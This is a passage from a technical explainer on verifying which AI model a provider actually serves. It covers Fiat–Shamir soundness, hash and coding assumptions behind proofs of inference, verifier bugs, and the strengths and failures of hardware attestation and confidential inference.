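In the interactive scheme, Anna sends a commitment x, Ben picks a random challenge, and Anna answers it. In the transformed version Anna computes the challenge herself as

c = H(v, x, m),

where H is a public hash function, v is her public key and m is the message she wants to sign. She publishes x, her answer and the message. Anyone can recompute c and check the answer as Ben would have done. Because x goes into the hash, Anna has to fix it before she learns the challenge, and changing x gives her a completely new one. In a longer protocol such as sumcheck, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far to get each new challenge.

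Unlike a conversation with a smart card, a transformed proof convinces everybody, so an auditor can publish it or show it to a judge.

However, a forger can now retry in private. With 20 challenge bits, a forger needs about a million attempts before the hash gives the challenge they prepared for, which takes a laptop around a second. Song describes a recent system, Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample*, that proves only a few randomly chosen blocks of a large language model. If the provider computed the choice of blocks itself, it could search for a convenient one in 12.5 milliseconds, so the system needs random numbers from an outside source.

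Designers can allow for retries by demanding a much smaller chance of error. FlashProve-Next allows for a provider that computes 2⁶⁴ hashes over the lifetime of the service, and keeps that provider's chance of ever passing off a bad response below 2⁻⁴⁰. At the default settings, each sample catches a bad response at least half the time, so the proof needs 105 samples, just over 64 + 40, from each of three groups of steps. If an outsider supplies the random seed, Song allows for only 2³⁰ attempts and accepts a 2⁻²⁰ chance of error, so 51 samples per group are enough. Solberg instead makes each attempt require more computation. Sable's prover must solve a puzzle that takes about 2³⁰ (a billion) hashes before it learns which pieces of committed data it must reveal.

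### What Pointcheval and Stern proved

Fiat and Shamir had no full proof that the transform was secure. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern, who had both designed identification schemes, supplied one in 1996. They treated the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a truly random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated.

Their proof adapts the idea of winding back time. A forger working alone gets no question from Ben but must ask the oracle for the hash of a commitment. Pointcheval and Stern run the forger twice, with the same random choices up to that request, and have the oracle return a different hash the second time. If both runs succeed, they produce valid answers to two different challenges on the same commitment, from which the extractor can compute Anna's secret.

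This argument is less efficient than the interactive one. If a forger computes q hashes and succeeds with probability ε, the double run works with probability only about ε²/q. Suppose a forger of Schnorr signatures computes 2⁶⁴ hashes and succeeds half the time. Repeating the double run until it works would take about 2¹³¹ steps. The best known algorithm for discrete logarithms on a typical 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out this forger, although nobody knows how to build one.

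A more basic gap is that a real hash function is a short public program, and nobody can change its output for a given input. The theorem rules out every attack that only queries the hash function for outputs, but an attacker can also read the program. Dagdelen, Fischlin and Gagliardoni noted in *The Fiat-Shamir Transformation in a Quantum World* (2013) that the transform had a general security proof only in the random oracle model.

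They also found that extending the proof to quantum attackers, who can query the oracle on many inputs at once, was probably hard. Two teams did so in 2019 for a broad class of schemes. Song doesn't claim that FlashProve-Next is secure against such attackers.

### From a contrived counterexample to a popular protocol

In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai constructed an identification scheme that is secure as a conversation but forgeable after the Fiat–Shamir transform, whichever hash function one uses. Roughly speaking, the scheme has an extra rule under which the verifier also accepts anyone who can show a short program that predicts the challenge. Nobody can predict the challenge when Ben chooses it at random, so the rule is harmless in a conversation. After the transform, the public hash function determines the challenge, so anyone can present that function as the program and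 be accepted.

No sensible designer would include that rule. Dagdelen and colleagues pointed out that the negative results usually relied on peculiar schemes like this one, which left open whether practical schemes were safe.

In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, which describes an attack on a standard succinct proof system built on GKR. GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum, works backwards through a computation with a sumcheck for each layer. For any hash function, the attackers could build a program and get the verifier to accept a false statement about its output. The attack doesn't need a weakness in the hash function or a mistake in the software.

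They also proved a stronger version. Given any program and any output, they could write a second program that behaves identically on every input, but for which the verifier would accept a proof that it produced the chosen output, whether or not it did. Testing the second program would not reveal the problem, so someone would have to examine its code.

The specially built programs compute the transform's own hash function. One remedy is to choose a hash function too complex to compute in any program the system can handle, which is possible because GKR systems usually limit the number of layers. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a modified transform that adds a proof of work, and proved that it resists this family of attacks in an idealised model. Polyhedra, a company that sells zero-knowledge proofs, also applied mitigations.

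Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the situations "still highly contrived" and did not expect the result to lead to practical attacks, but wrote that it makes general proofs of security for the transform impossible. Matthew Green was more critical of the idealised models, writing in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that they can inspire confidence in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". The two assessments are compatible. A designer can no longer rely on a general theorem and has to argue that a particular protocol is safe for the particular programs it is used with.

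How much the 2025 paper's attack matters for proofs about language models depends largely on who writes the program. zkGPT uses GKR, and Sable uses it for its lookup tables. But in Sable the program is a fixed, published version of an ordinary language model, and the provider supplies only the weights and the text. The 2025 paper gives no attack on such a program. The result is more relevant when a provider compiles its own circuit, as in zkLLMPoT. An auditor there should compile the circuit independently from an agreed description, because checking that the provider's circuit gives the right outputs isn't enough.

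Solberg plans to use recursion to shrink Sable's proofs, which would bring them closer to the 2025 setting. A recursive proof shows that somebody ran the verifier of another proof and that it accepted. This inner verifier has to recompute the challenges, so the program under proof would contain the hash function, which also rules out the first remedy. The program would still be an ordinary verifier rather than one built to deceive, and there is no published attack on that case.

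### What the main systems assume

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, describes certificates of correct computation as secure "under standard cryptographic assumptions". This description fits some proofs about AI models but not all.

According to Solberg, FlashProve uses the hash function BLAKE2b. Sable uses its successor, BLAKE3. An attacker who could find two inputs with the same hash could change data after committing to it. Nobody has proved that finding such a pair is hard, even assuming that a famous problem like factoring is hard. Confidence in BLAKE2b comes from public scrutiny, as it does for Stern's decoding problem. BLAKE2b's predecessor, BLAKE, was a finalist in NIST's competition for a new hash standard, where cryptographers spent years attacking it. BLAKE3 is a faster version from 2020 with fewer rounds of mixing.

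zkLLM and zkGPT rely on elliptic curves. Song reports that both use a commitment scheme called Hyrax, which is secure if discrete logarithms on the curve are hard to compute. Solberg describes zkLLM's commitment as pairing-based instead. A pairing is an operation on certain curves that lets a verifier check products of hidden numbers, and it needs somewhat stronger assumptions. The curve used in zkLLM supports pairings, which may explain the disagreement.

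South and colleagues used a toolkit called ezkl, whose proofs rely on pairings and need a one-time setup in which participants generate public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who knew the number could forge proofs, so each participant contributes a share and then deletes it. The number stays secret as long as at least one participant is honest.

| System | Hash function or hard problem | What else the guarantee depends on | Would Shor's quantum algorithm break it? |
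|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | BLAKE2b | Tests based on Reed–Solomon codes | No |
| Sable | BLAKE3 | The same kind of tests, with proven bounds | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Poseidon2, plus AES-256 for hiding | The same kind of tests, with an unfinished analysis for the newest version | No |
| zkLLM and zkGPT | Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | Nothing comparable | Yes |
| ezkl | Pairings on elliptic curves | Deletion of the setup secret | Yes |
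| Anchuri and colleagues | A hash function | A conjecture that false traces are hard to construct | No |

The conjecture in the last row is fully custom, since it dates only from March 2026. A quantum computer would let people forge new proofs in the elliptic-curve systems, but a proof that an auditor stored before such a machine existed would still be good evidence.

Commercial systems can be harder to assess. Attestable, a startup that launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding, advertises practical zero-knowledge proofs of inference. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that the company had not named its proof system or published any security parameters. Without that information, a customer can't tell which assumptions the soundness of its proofs depends on.

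### Hash functions designed for proofs

Song chose Poseidon2 because BLAKE3 is slow to prove. Computers evaluate BLAKE3 quickly because it shuffles and combines bits, but a proof system has to turn each of those operations into equations over a finite field. Sable's verifier performs about 4.2 million BLAKE3 steps to check a 4,096-token proof. A recursive proof must cover all of them, and at Solberg's measured rate of 2.8 microseconds per step, proving the equations alone would take about 12 seconds. Solberg expects a hash function designed for proofs to make recursion several times faster, but kept BLAKE3 to avoid adding another assumption.

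The best-known hash function of this kind is Poseidon, from 2019, and Poseidon2 is a faster version from 2023. Both calculate with numbers modulo a prime. Their main scrambling step raises a number to a small power, often the fifth, so each round corresponds to a short equation.

Short equations also help attackers. In the simplest case, ten rounds of fifth powers give a polynomial of degree 5¹⁰, about ten million, and a computer can find the roots of a polynomial of that degree. Thirty rounds give a degree of about 10²¹, which is too high to solve unless the equations have a shortcut. Solving polynomial systems is NP-hard in general, but as with knapsacks, that doesn't show that the particular systems used here are hard.

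Several similar designs turned out to have shortcuts. In 2024 an attack called FreeLunch undermined full versions of three of them, Griffin, Arion and Anemoi. Later that year the Ethereum Foundation started paying researchers to attack Poseidon, which it was considering for the Ethereum blockchain, and offered bounties for breaking versions with fewer rounds. In 2025 Ziyu Zhao and Jintai Ding claimed several of the bounties with a root-finding method that was about 8,000 times faster than earlier ones on the smallest version. Antoine Bak and colleagues claimed more in early 2026 with a different algebraic method.

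These attacks did not reach the full number of rounds that Poseidon's designers recommend. Researchers attack weakened versions of every serious hash function first, so the bounties alone are no reason for alarm. The speed of the progress is more worrying because it suggests that cryptanalysts hadn't yet tried all the obvious methods on Poseidon, whereas BLAKE2b went through that early testing more than a decade ago.

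Song's security argument assumes that Poseidon2 behaves like an ideal random permutation. It also uses an idealised hash, random yet simple enough to describe inside a proof, but only to show that the prover must know the trace. If someone found a practical attack on Poseidon2, a provider might be able to open one commitment to two different values, and its proofs would then no longer tie a reply to one model.

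### The coding conjecture that failed in 2025

Sable, FlashProve and FlashProve-Next all encode committed data with Reed–Solomon codes, the error-correcting codes that help Sable's verifier catch substituted weights. A cheating prover could also commit to a string that isn't a correct encoding of any data. The verifier checks random positions to detect this, and each check is more likely to fail the further the string is from every correct encoding.

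To save work, the prover uses random multipliers to combine many strings into one, and the verifier tests only the combination. This is safe if errors in the original strings almost always also appear in the combination. A theorem that guarantees this is called a proximity gap.

In 2020 Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved a proximity gap for strings that differ from correct encodings in up to a fraction 1 − √ρ of positions, where ρ is the length of the original list divided by the length of the encoding. They conjectured that it holds almost up to 1 − ρ. Sable's encoding doubles the length, so ρ is 1/2 and the two limits are 29% and 50%. Roughly speaking, a cheat survives each check with probability 0.71 under the proven bound and 0.5 under the conjecture. Since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, the proven bound requires twice as many checks as the conjecture.

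Sable makes 153 checks. According to Solberg, this limits a cheater's chance of success to about 2⁻⁷³, and the puzzle, which takes 2³⁰ hashes, lowers it to 2⁻¹⁰³. Under the conjecture, about 74 checks would have been enough, and the proof would have been smaller. Many developers of blockchain proofs relied on the conjecture to set their parameters in exchange for smaller proofs.

In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the strongest form of the conjecture, as did other researchers working independently. Their counterexamples, which lie close to the limit of 1 − ρ, removed the justification for the most aggressive parameters. They didn't refute weaker versions of the conjecture that stay further below that limit, or provide a way to forge proofs. The following month the Ethereum Foundation set targets for the teams building provers for its blockchain: 100 bits of provable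 security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of December.

The refutation doesn't affect Sable, because Solberg used only proven bounds. The newest version of FlashProve-Next can run with 72 or 100 checks, but this depends on an analysis Song hasn't finished. With about 128 checks, it can use a more conservative and better understood bound.

This failure was easier to fix than those of most broken schemes from the 1990s. The conjecture affected how many positions a verifier should check, and checking more of them restores the guarantee but makes the proofs bigger. By contrast, adding rounds would not have fixed the graph homomorphism protocol.

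### Programming errors in the verifier

Even if every assumption holds, a verifier can accept false proofs when software applies the Fiat–Shamir transform incorrectly. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) surveyed open-source proof software and found such errors in 36 implementations, covering 12 proof systems. The usual mistake was to leave part of the public statement out of the hash.

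In Schnorr's scheme, the verifier checks that gʸ × vᶜ = x. If a program computes the challenge c from x alone, a forger can choose x, compute c, pick any y and solve the equation for the public key v. The verifier will accept the proof even though the forger doesn't know that key's secret exponent. This attack doesn't work against Anna's existing key, but in many applications the prover chooses part of the statement. Solana, a large blockchain, patched an error of this type in April 2025 that could have let an attacker create unlimited amounts of some tokens.

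Proofs about language models can also contain mistakes that have nothing to do with BLAKE3 or Reed–Solomon codes. Solberg tested a forgery that exploits sums wrapping around modulo Sable's prime. The forgery changed every token that a small test model generated. Sable rejects it, but would have accepted it if one of the limits on the size of the numbers had been slightly looser.

Developers can fix a bug in the verifier, and an auditor can then run stored proofs through the corrected program to find the false ones. But if someone breaks the hash function, proofs made after the break are worthless, even with correct software, until the designers replace the hash function.

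### What machine-checked proofs cover

Computer-checked proofs can remove some of these doubts. FlashProve's Lean proofs cover its protocol but not its programs. Song's Lean development contains 696 definitions and theorems with no unproved placeholders, but some of its main theorems show that the verifier is sound only under certain cryptographic assumptions, including the security of the commitment scheme based on Reed–Solomon codes. Nobody has proved in Lean that Poseidon2 has no shortcut, and cryptographers don't know how to.

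In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, describes using the AI model Claude to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero-knowledge to hash-based proof systems. This gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but Dalal considered it no substitute for a thorough review, since experts also have to judge whether the assumptions and definitions are the right ones. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about software in *The proof is in the spec*. A checked proof applies to a model of the program and to a written specification, and either can be wrong.

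*ArkLib* is a Lean library of machine-checked results about the building blocks of these systems, including sumcheck, the Fiat–Shamir transform and tests for Reed–Solomon codes. Connecting the mathematics to the code that people run is a separate task. Many production provers are written in Rust, so engineers use other tools to translate the code into Lean and prove that it matches the mathematics. A project under the Ethereum Foundation has tried this on parts of two widely used systems, Plonky3 and RISC Zero.

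AI has made such work much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. For a proof of inference, the verifier is the most urgent code to check. It is much smaller than the prover, and a bug in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false proof. But the prover's code matters for secrecy. If it reused random numbers that should be fresh, its proofs could reveal the weights and still pass verification.

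## Hardware attestation: an identification scheme that vouches for running code

If an AI company published a Feige–Fiat–Shamir public key for its audited model, a customer could confirm only that somebody had the matching secret key. Hardware attestation makes a secret key more useful by putting it in a chip that uses it to sign a description of the software on its machine. This slows a well-configured server by only a few percent, far less overhead than FlashProve adds, but customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software on the machine and whoever can open the server's case.

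### A signature on the loaded software

The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, and this hash is called the measurement. Ben, who wants to check the machine, sends a fresh random number as his challenge. The chip answers with

σ = Sign(measurement, challenge, extra data).

Ben checks the signature, makes sure it covers his challenge, and compares the measurement with the hash of software he trusts. Without the challenge, a provider could record a signature while running the trusted software and replay it after changing the software.

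Brickell and Li (2009) pointed out in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that anyone can forge a measurement, so it needs a signature that only a genuine chip can produce. A signature without a measurement would show only that Ben had reached a genuine chip.

The software can put a newly generated public key in the extra data. Ben encrypts his question with that key, so only the measured software can read it. This blocks the relay fraud, in which a dishonest provider passes Ben's challenge to an honest machine and answers his question from a different one.

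### A protected virtual machine with a GPU

Large language models run on GPUs, so both the processor and the GPUs have to attest. The processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a virtual computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the server's operator can't read or alter it. Intel (2026) describes the procedure for its own processors and NVIDIA's GPUs:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine's software. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and set up an encrypted channel.
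2. A program in the virtual machine takes a random challenge and collects one signed report from the processor and one from each GPU.
3. Intel's verification service checks the processor's report. It forwards the GPU reports to a service run by NVIDIA, which compares them with reference values for genuine drivers and firmware.
4. Intel's service returns a signed token with both results, and the customer decides whether to send a prompt.

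The GPU section of Intel's sample token lists the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements matched, and whether debugging was off. It has no entry for a model or its weights, so a server could pass these GPU checks with any model loaded.

Evidence about the weights has to come from the virtual machine. If the weights are part of the image it starts from, the measurement can cover them. If they load later, the software can hash them and put the hash in the extra data. The chip signs whatever hash the software supplies, so Ben has to know that the software hashes the weights it runs. To check this, he needs its source code and a way to build the program himself and get the same measurement. If the weights are neither in the image nor hashed by the software, the measurement identifies only a general serving program, which could also run a cheaper model.

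The weights can stay secret throughout. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the company encrypts and signs the weights before distributing them. They can then be used only on a machine that has passed attestation.

### Identifying a genuine chip anonymously

A certified key also works as a serial number. In a data centre this is harmless, but a laptop that signed with the same key everywhere would let websites track its owner. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes two simple remedies. All chips could share one key, but if someone stole it, nobody could tell real chips from fakes. Or an authority could certify a new key whenever a chip needed one, but the authority would always have to be online and could reveal which chip held which key.

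Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen found a better solution in 2004, direct anonymous attestation. The chip picks a secret number f. An issuer signs f without seeing it, which gives the chip and its computer three numbers A, e and v such that

Aᵉ × Rᶠ × Sᵛ = Z (mod n),

where n, R, S and Z are public. (The real scheme splits f into two parts.) The issuer can compute A because it knows the factors of n, like the trusted centre in Fiat and Shamir's 1986 scheme. To identify itself, the chip proves in zero-knowledge that it knows numbers that fit the equation. The proof extends Schnorr's protocol to several secrets, and the Fiat–Shamir transform turns it into a signature. Ben learns that a genuine chip signed, but not which one.

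Ben also needs a way to reject stolen keys. The chip therefore sends a pseudonym N = ζᶠ, where ζ is a public number, and proves that the exponent is the same f. For example, suppose powers are taken modulo 23 and f = 7. With ζ = 2, the pseudonym is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. With ζ = 3, it is 2, the remainder of 3⁷ = 2,187. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could tell that the two pseudonyms came from the same chip. But if a thief publishes f = 7, Ben can compute the pseudonym for ζ = 2 himself and reject a chip that sends 13. Ben can also insist on the same ζ every time, which lets him notice a chip that identifies itself suspiciously often.

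The scheme's security against forgery depends on the strong RSA assumption. Given n and a random number u, nobody should be able to find a root of u modulo n, even if they can choose which root to find. This is a stronger assumption than the hardness of factoring. Anonymity depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which in the example means nobody can link the 13 to the 2. The proofs also treat the hash function as a random oracle.

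The 2004 scheme cannot exclude a stolen key if the thief keeps it private and uses a new ζ each time. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Brickell and Li (2007) based on the same assumptions, adds a way to do so. Verifiers keep a list of suspicious signatures, each with its base and pseudonym. Every chip must prove that its own f would not produce any of the listed pseudonyms, which a chip that made one of those signatures cannot do.

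The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, adopted direct anonymous attestation for the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip for computers. *One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) states that manufacturers had implemented the original protocol in millions of chips. Intel built EPID into its processors.

The published versions had flaws, however. Smyth, Ryan and Chen, in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, found and fixed a weakness in the original scheme's privacy. The next standard, TPM 2.0, was built around a Schnorr proof on an elliptic curve. Camenisch and colleagues explained that its published security proofs were wrong. The host computer could also use the chip's commands to raise numbers of its choice to the chip's secret exponent, which on a typical curve could reduce the security from 128 bits to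 85. The problem was in the commands around Schnorr's protocol, not in the protocol itself. By 2017 the standards body had adopted some of the team's fixes and was reviewing the rest.

Intel discontinued its attestation service for EPID on 2 April 2025. Its newer products use only ECDSA, an ordinary digital signature on elliptic curves. Intel said in 2022 that data-centre customers preferred ECDSA because it gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Zero-knowledge proofs have therefore largely disappeared from attestation on the servers that matter for AI. This makes little difference to an auditor, since an AI company has no obvious need to hide which of its servers signed.

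### Running the audit inside the hardware

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed using attestation for both the audit and the later service. Their design has three stages:

1. The provider can first send its encrypted model to a protected machine, which makes a compressed version and signs the hashes of both.
2. For the audit, the auditor and the provider each check a protected machine's attestation. The auditor sends it the encrypted test program and questions, and the provider sends the encrypted weights. The machine runs the test and publishes the result, with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the model and the test.
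3. To serve customers, a protected machine loads the weights and shuts down if their hash doesn't match the audited one. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

If the hardware and software work as intended, this supports the possession, audit and reply claims together. It also keeps fresh questions useful for longer. The machine releases only one overall result, so the provider never sees the questions and can't prepare its next model for them. Luck and colleagues had suggested secure multiparty computation for the same purpose.

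The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the model had to run on CPUs. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 4 bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected machine, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
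| 4 cores without protection | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without protection, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The protection reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it required a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for the unprotected processor. According to the same table, the protected machine costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

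Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could have the compressed model audited and deploy the full one, because the first stage links the two. But the link shows only how the machine made the compressed copy, and the two models may behave differently, as with FlashProve's integer version of Maverick. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full one on general knowledge, although a difference in context size also contributed.

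### Cost on current GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU version could reduce the overhead to about five times. Measurements on newer chips suggest it can be far lower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. With it on, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight.

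The GPU's calculations took no longer than before. The extra time came from encrypting what the chips send one another. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, so software that sent instructions one at a time became much slower, and standard serving software lost 30% to 40% of its speed. Recording a sequence of instructions in advance removed most of the loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, but they note that NVIDIA reports similar results. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, and they assumed the system was secure.

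A company that serves a model on 1,000 GPUs would have to buy 10 to 30 more to make up for a slowdown of 1% to 3%. Proving every request with FlashProve would take many thousands more.

| | Hardware attestation | Proof of inference (FlashProve) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | About 1% to 3% if well configured | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time |
| Model covered | The served model in its usual number format | An integer version |
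| Part of the reply covered | All of it, if the software signs replies | One token by default |
| What the customer must trust | The manufacturer, the firmware, the measured software and physical security | The hash function, the proof's mathematics and the verifier program |
| What stays hidden | Weights, and prompts from the provider too | Weights, but the provider sees the prompts |

Attestation can also cover system prompts, filters and smaller helper models if they run inside the protected machine. It doesn't stop customers from learning about the weights by asking the model many questions, which Schnabl and colleagues list as a remaining gap.

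### Private inference at AI companies

AI companies have become interested in this hardware mainly for secrecy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out design principles and security risks for such systems. Irregular described the goals as better security for model weights and more privacy for users' data. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI talk at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Tetali argued that confidential computing and attestation can strengthen both privacy and safeguards against misuse.

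In November 2026 OpenAI said it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). Other companies already sell it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that runs inference in a confidential virtual machine and uses Intel's service to check that machine. Google Cloud offers software that encrypts a customer's prompts so that only an attested server can read them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta have such systems in production, and gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027.

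A private service can protect prompts without identifying its model. The customer has to know that the software won't pass the prompt on, and that can be true whatever weights the software runs. To use its private service as evidence for the reply claim, a company would have to include the hash of the weights in what the hardware signs, and an auditor would have to publish the same hash.

### When the measured software is wrong

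Two incidents in November 2026 showed how attested services can fail without anyone breaking the chip. In one, Phala, which sells only private inference, suffered a breach on a server running in a developer bypass mode. According to Miller, the hardware would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

At NEAR AI, the flaw was in software inside the protected machine. The company used the serving program SGLang, which can update a model's weights while running. The update function can run data it receives as code, so an administrator is supposed to protect it with a password, but NEAR AI had not set one. A second bug, in the company's own software, let an outside request through, and an attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November.

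A measurement taken at startup would presumably still have matched the approved software during the attack, because the attacker's code arrived later. Legitimate weight updates raise the same problem, since if the software can replace the weights after hashing them, the signed hash may no longer describe the model that is answering.

Somebody therefore has to check the source code for such possibilities. The company teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions needed no password, but it missed the two steps that the attacker later used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a shared component. An error almost anywhere in the serving software can make a valid attestation misleading, which is not the case for a proof of inference.

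The chips and their firmware are harder still to inspect. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, studied NVIDIA's system, most of which is closed to outsiders. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values for its own GPUs, even when a customer runs a local copy of the verification program, so a customer who distrusts NVIDIA has little independent evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but the model's weights and the audit questions less safe, since breaking any one of the systems is enough to leak them.

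NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), but the newer Blackwell chips encrypt both.

### Who can reach the key

Even perfect software would not help if somebody extracted the chip's key, because the attacker could then sign any measurement and a verifier couldn't distinguish that signature from a real one. Brickell and Li therefore made it an explicit prerequisite that the key can't be extracted. In 2025 several research teams showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of Intel's and AMD's chips. Both companies replied that such attacks fall outside the threats their products cover.

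That answer may satisfy a bank that rents a server and worries about other tenants or a curious administrator. It is less reassuring for proofs of model identity, because the suspected party may own the data centre. An AI company with its own data centre could take a server apart without interruption, and it would need to extract only one key that verifiers still accept. A company that rents its servers from a cloud provider would need the provider's help or a way around its physical security.

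Nobody can revoke a stolen key until someone learns of the theft, and a company that had extracted its own key would have strong reason not to disclose it. Rechecking old attestations wouldn't expose the theft either, because a false attestation signed with a genuine key always passes the signature check. By contrast, rechecking stored proofs of inference can reveal false ones once a bug in the verifier is fixed.
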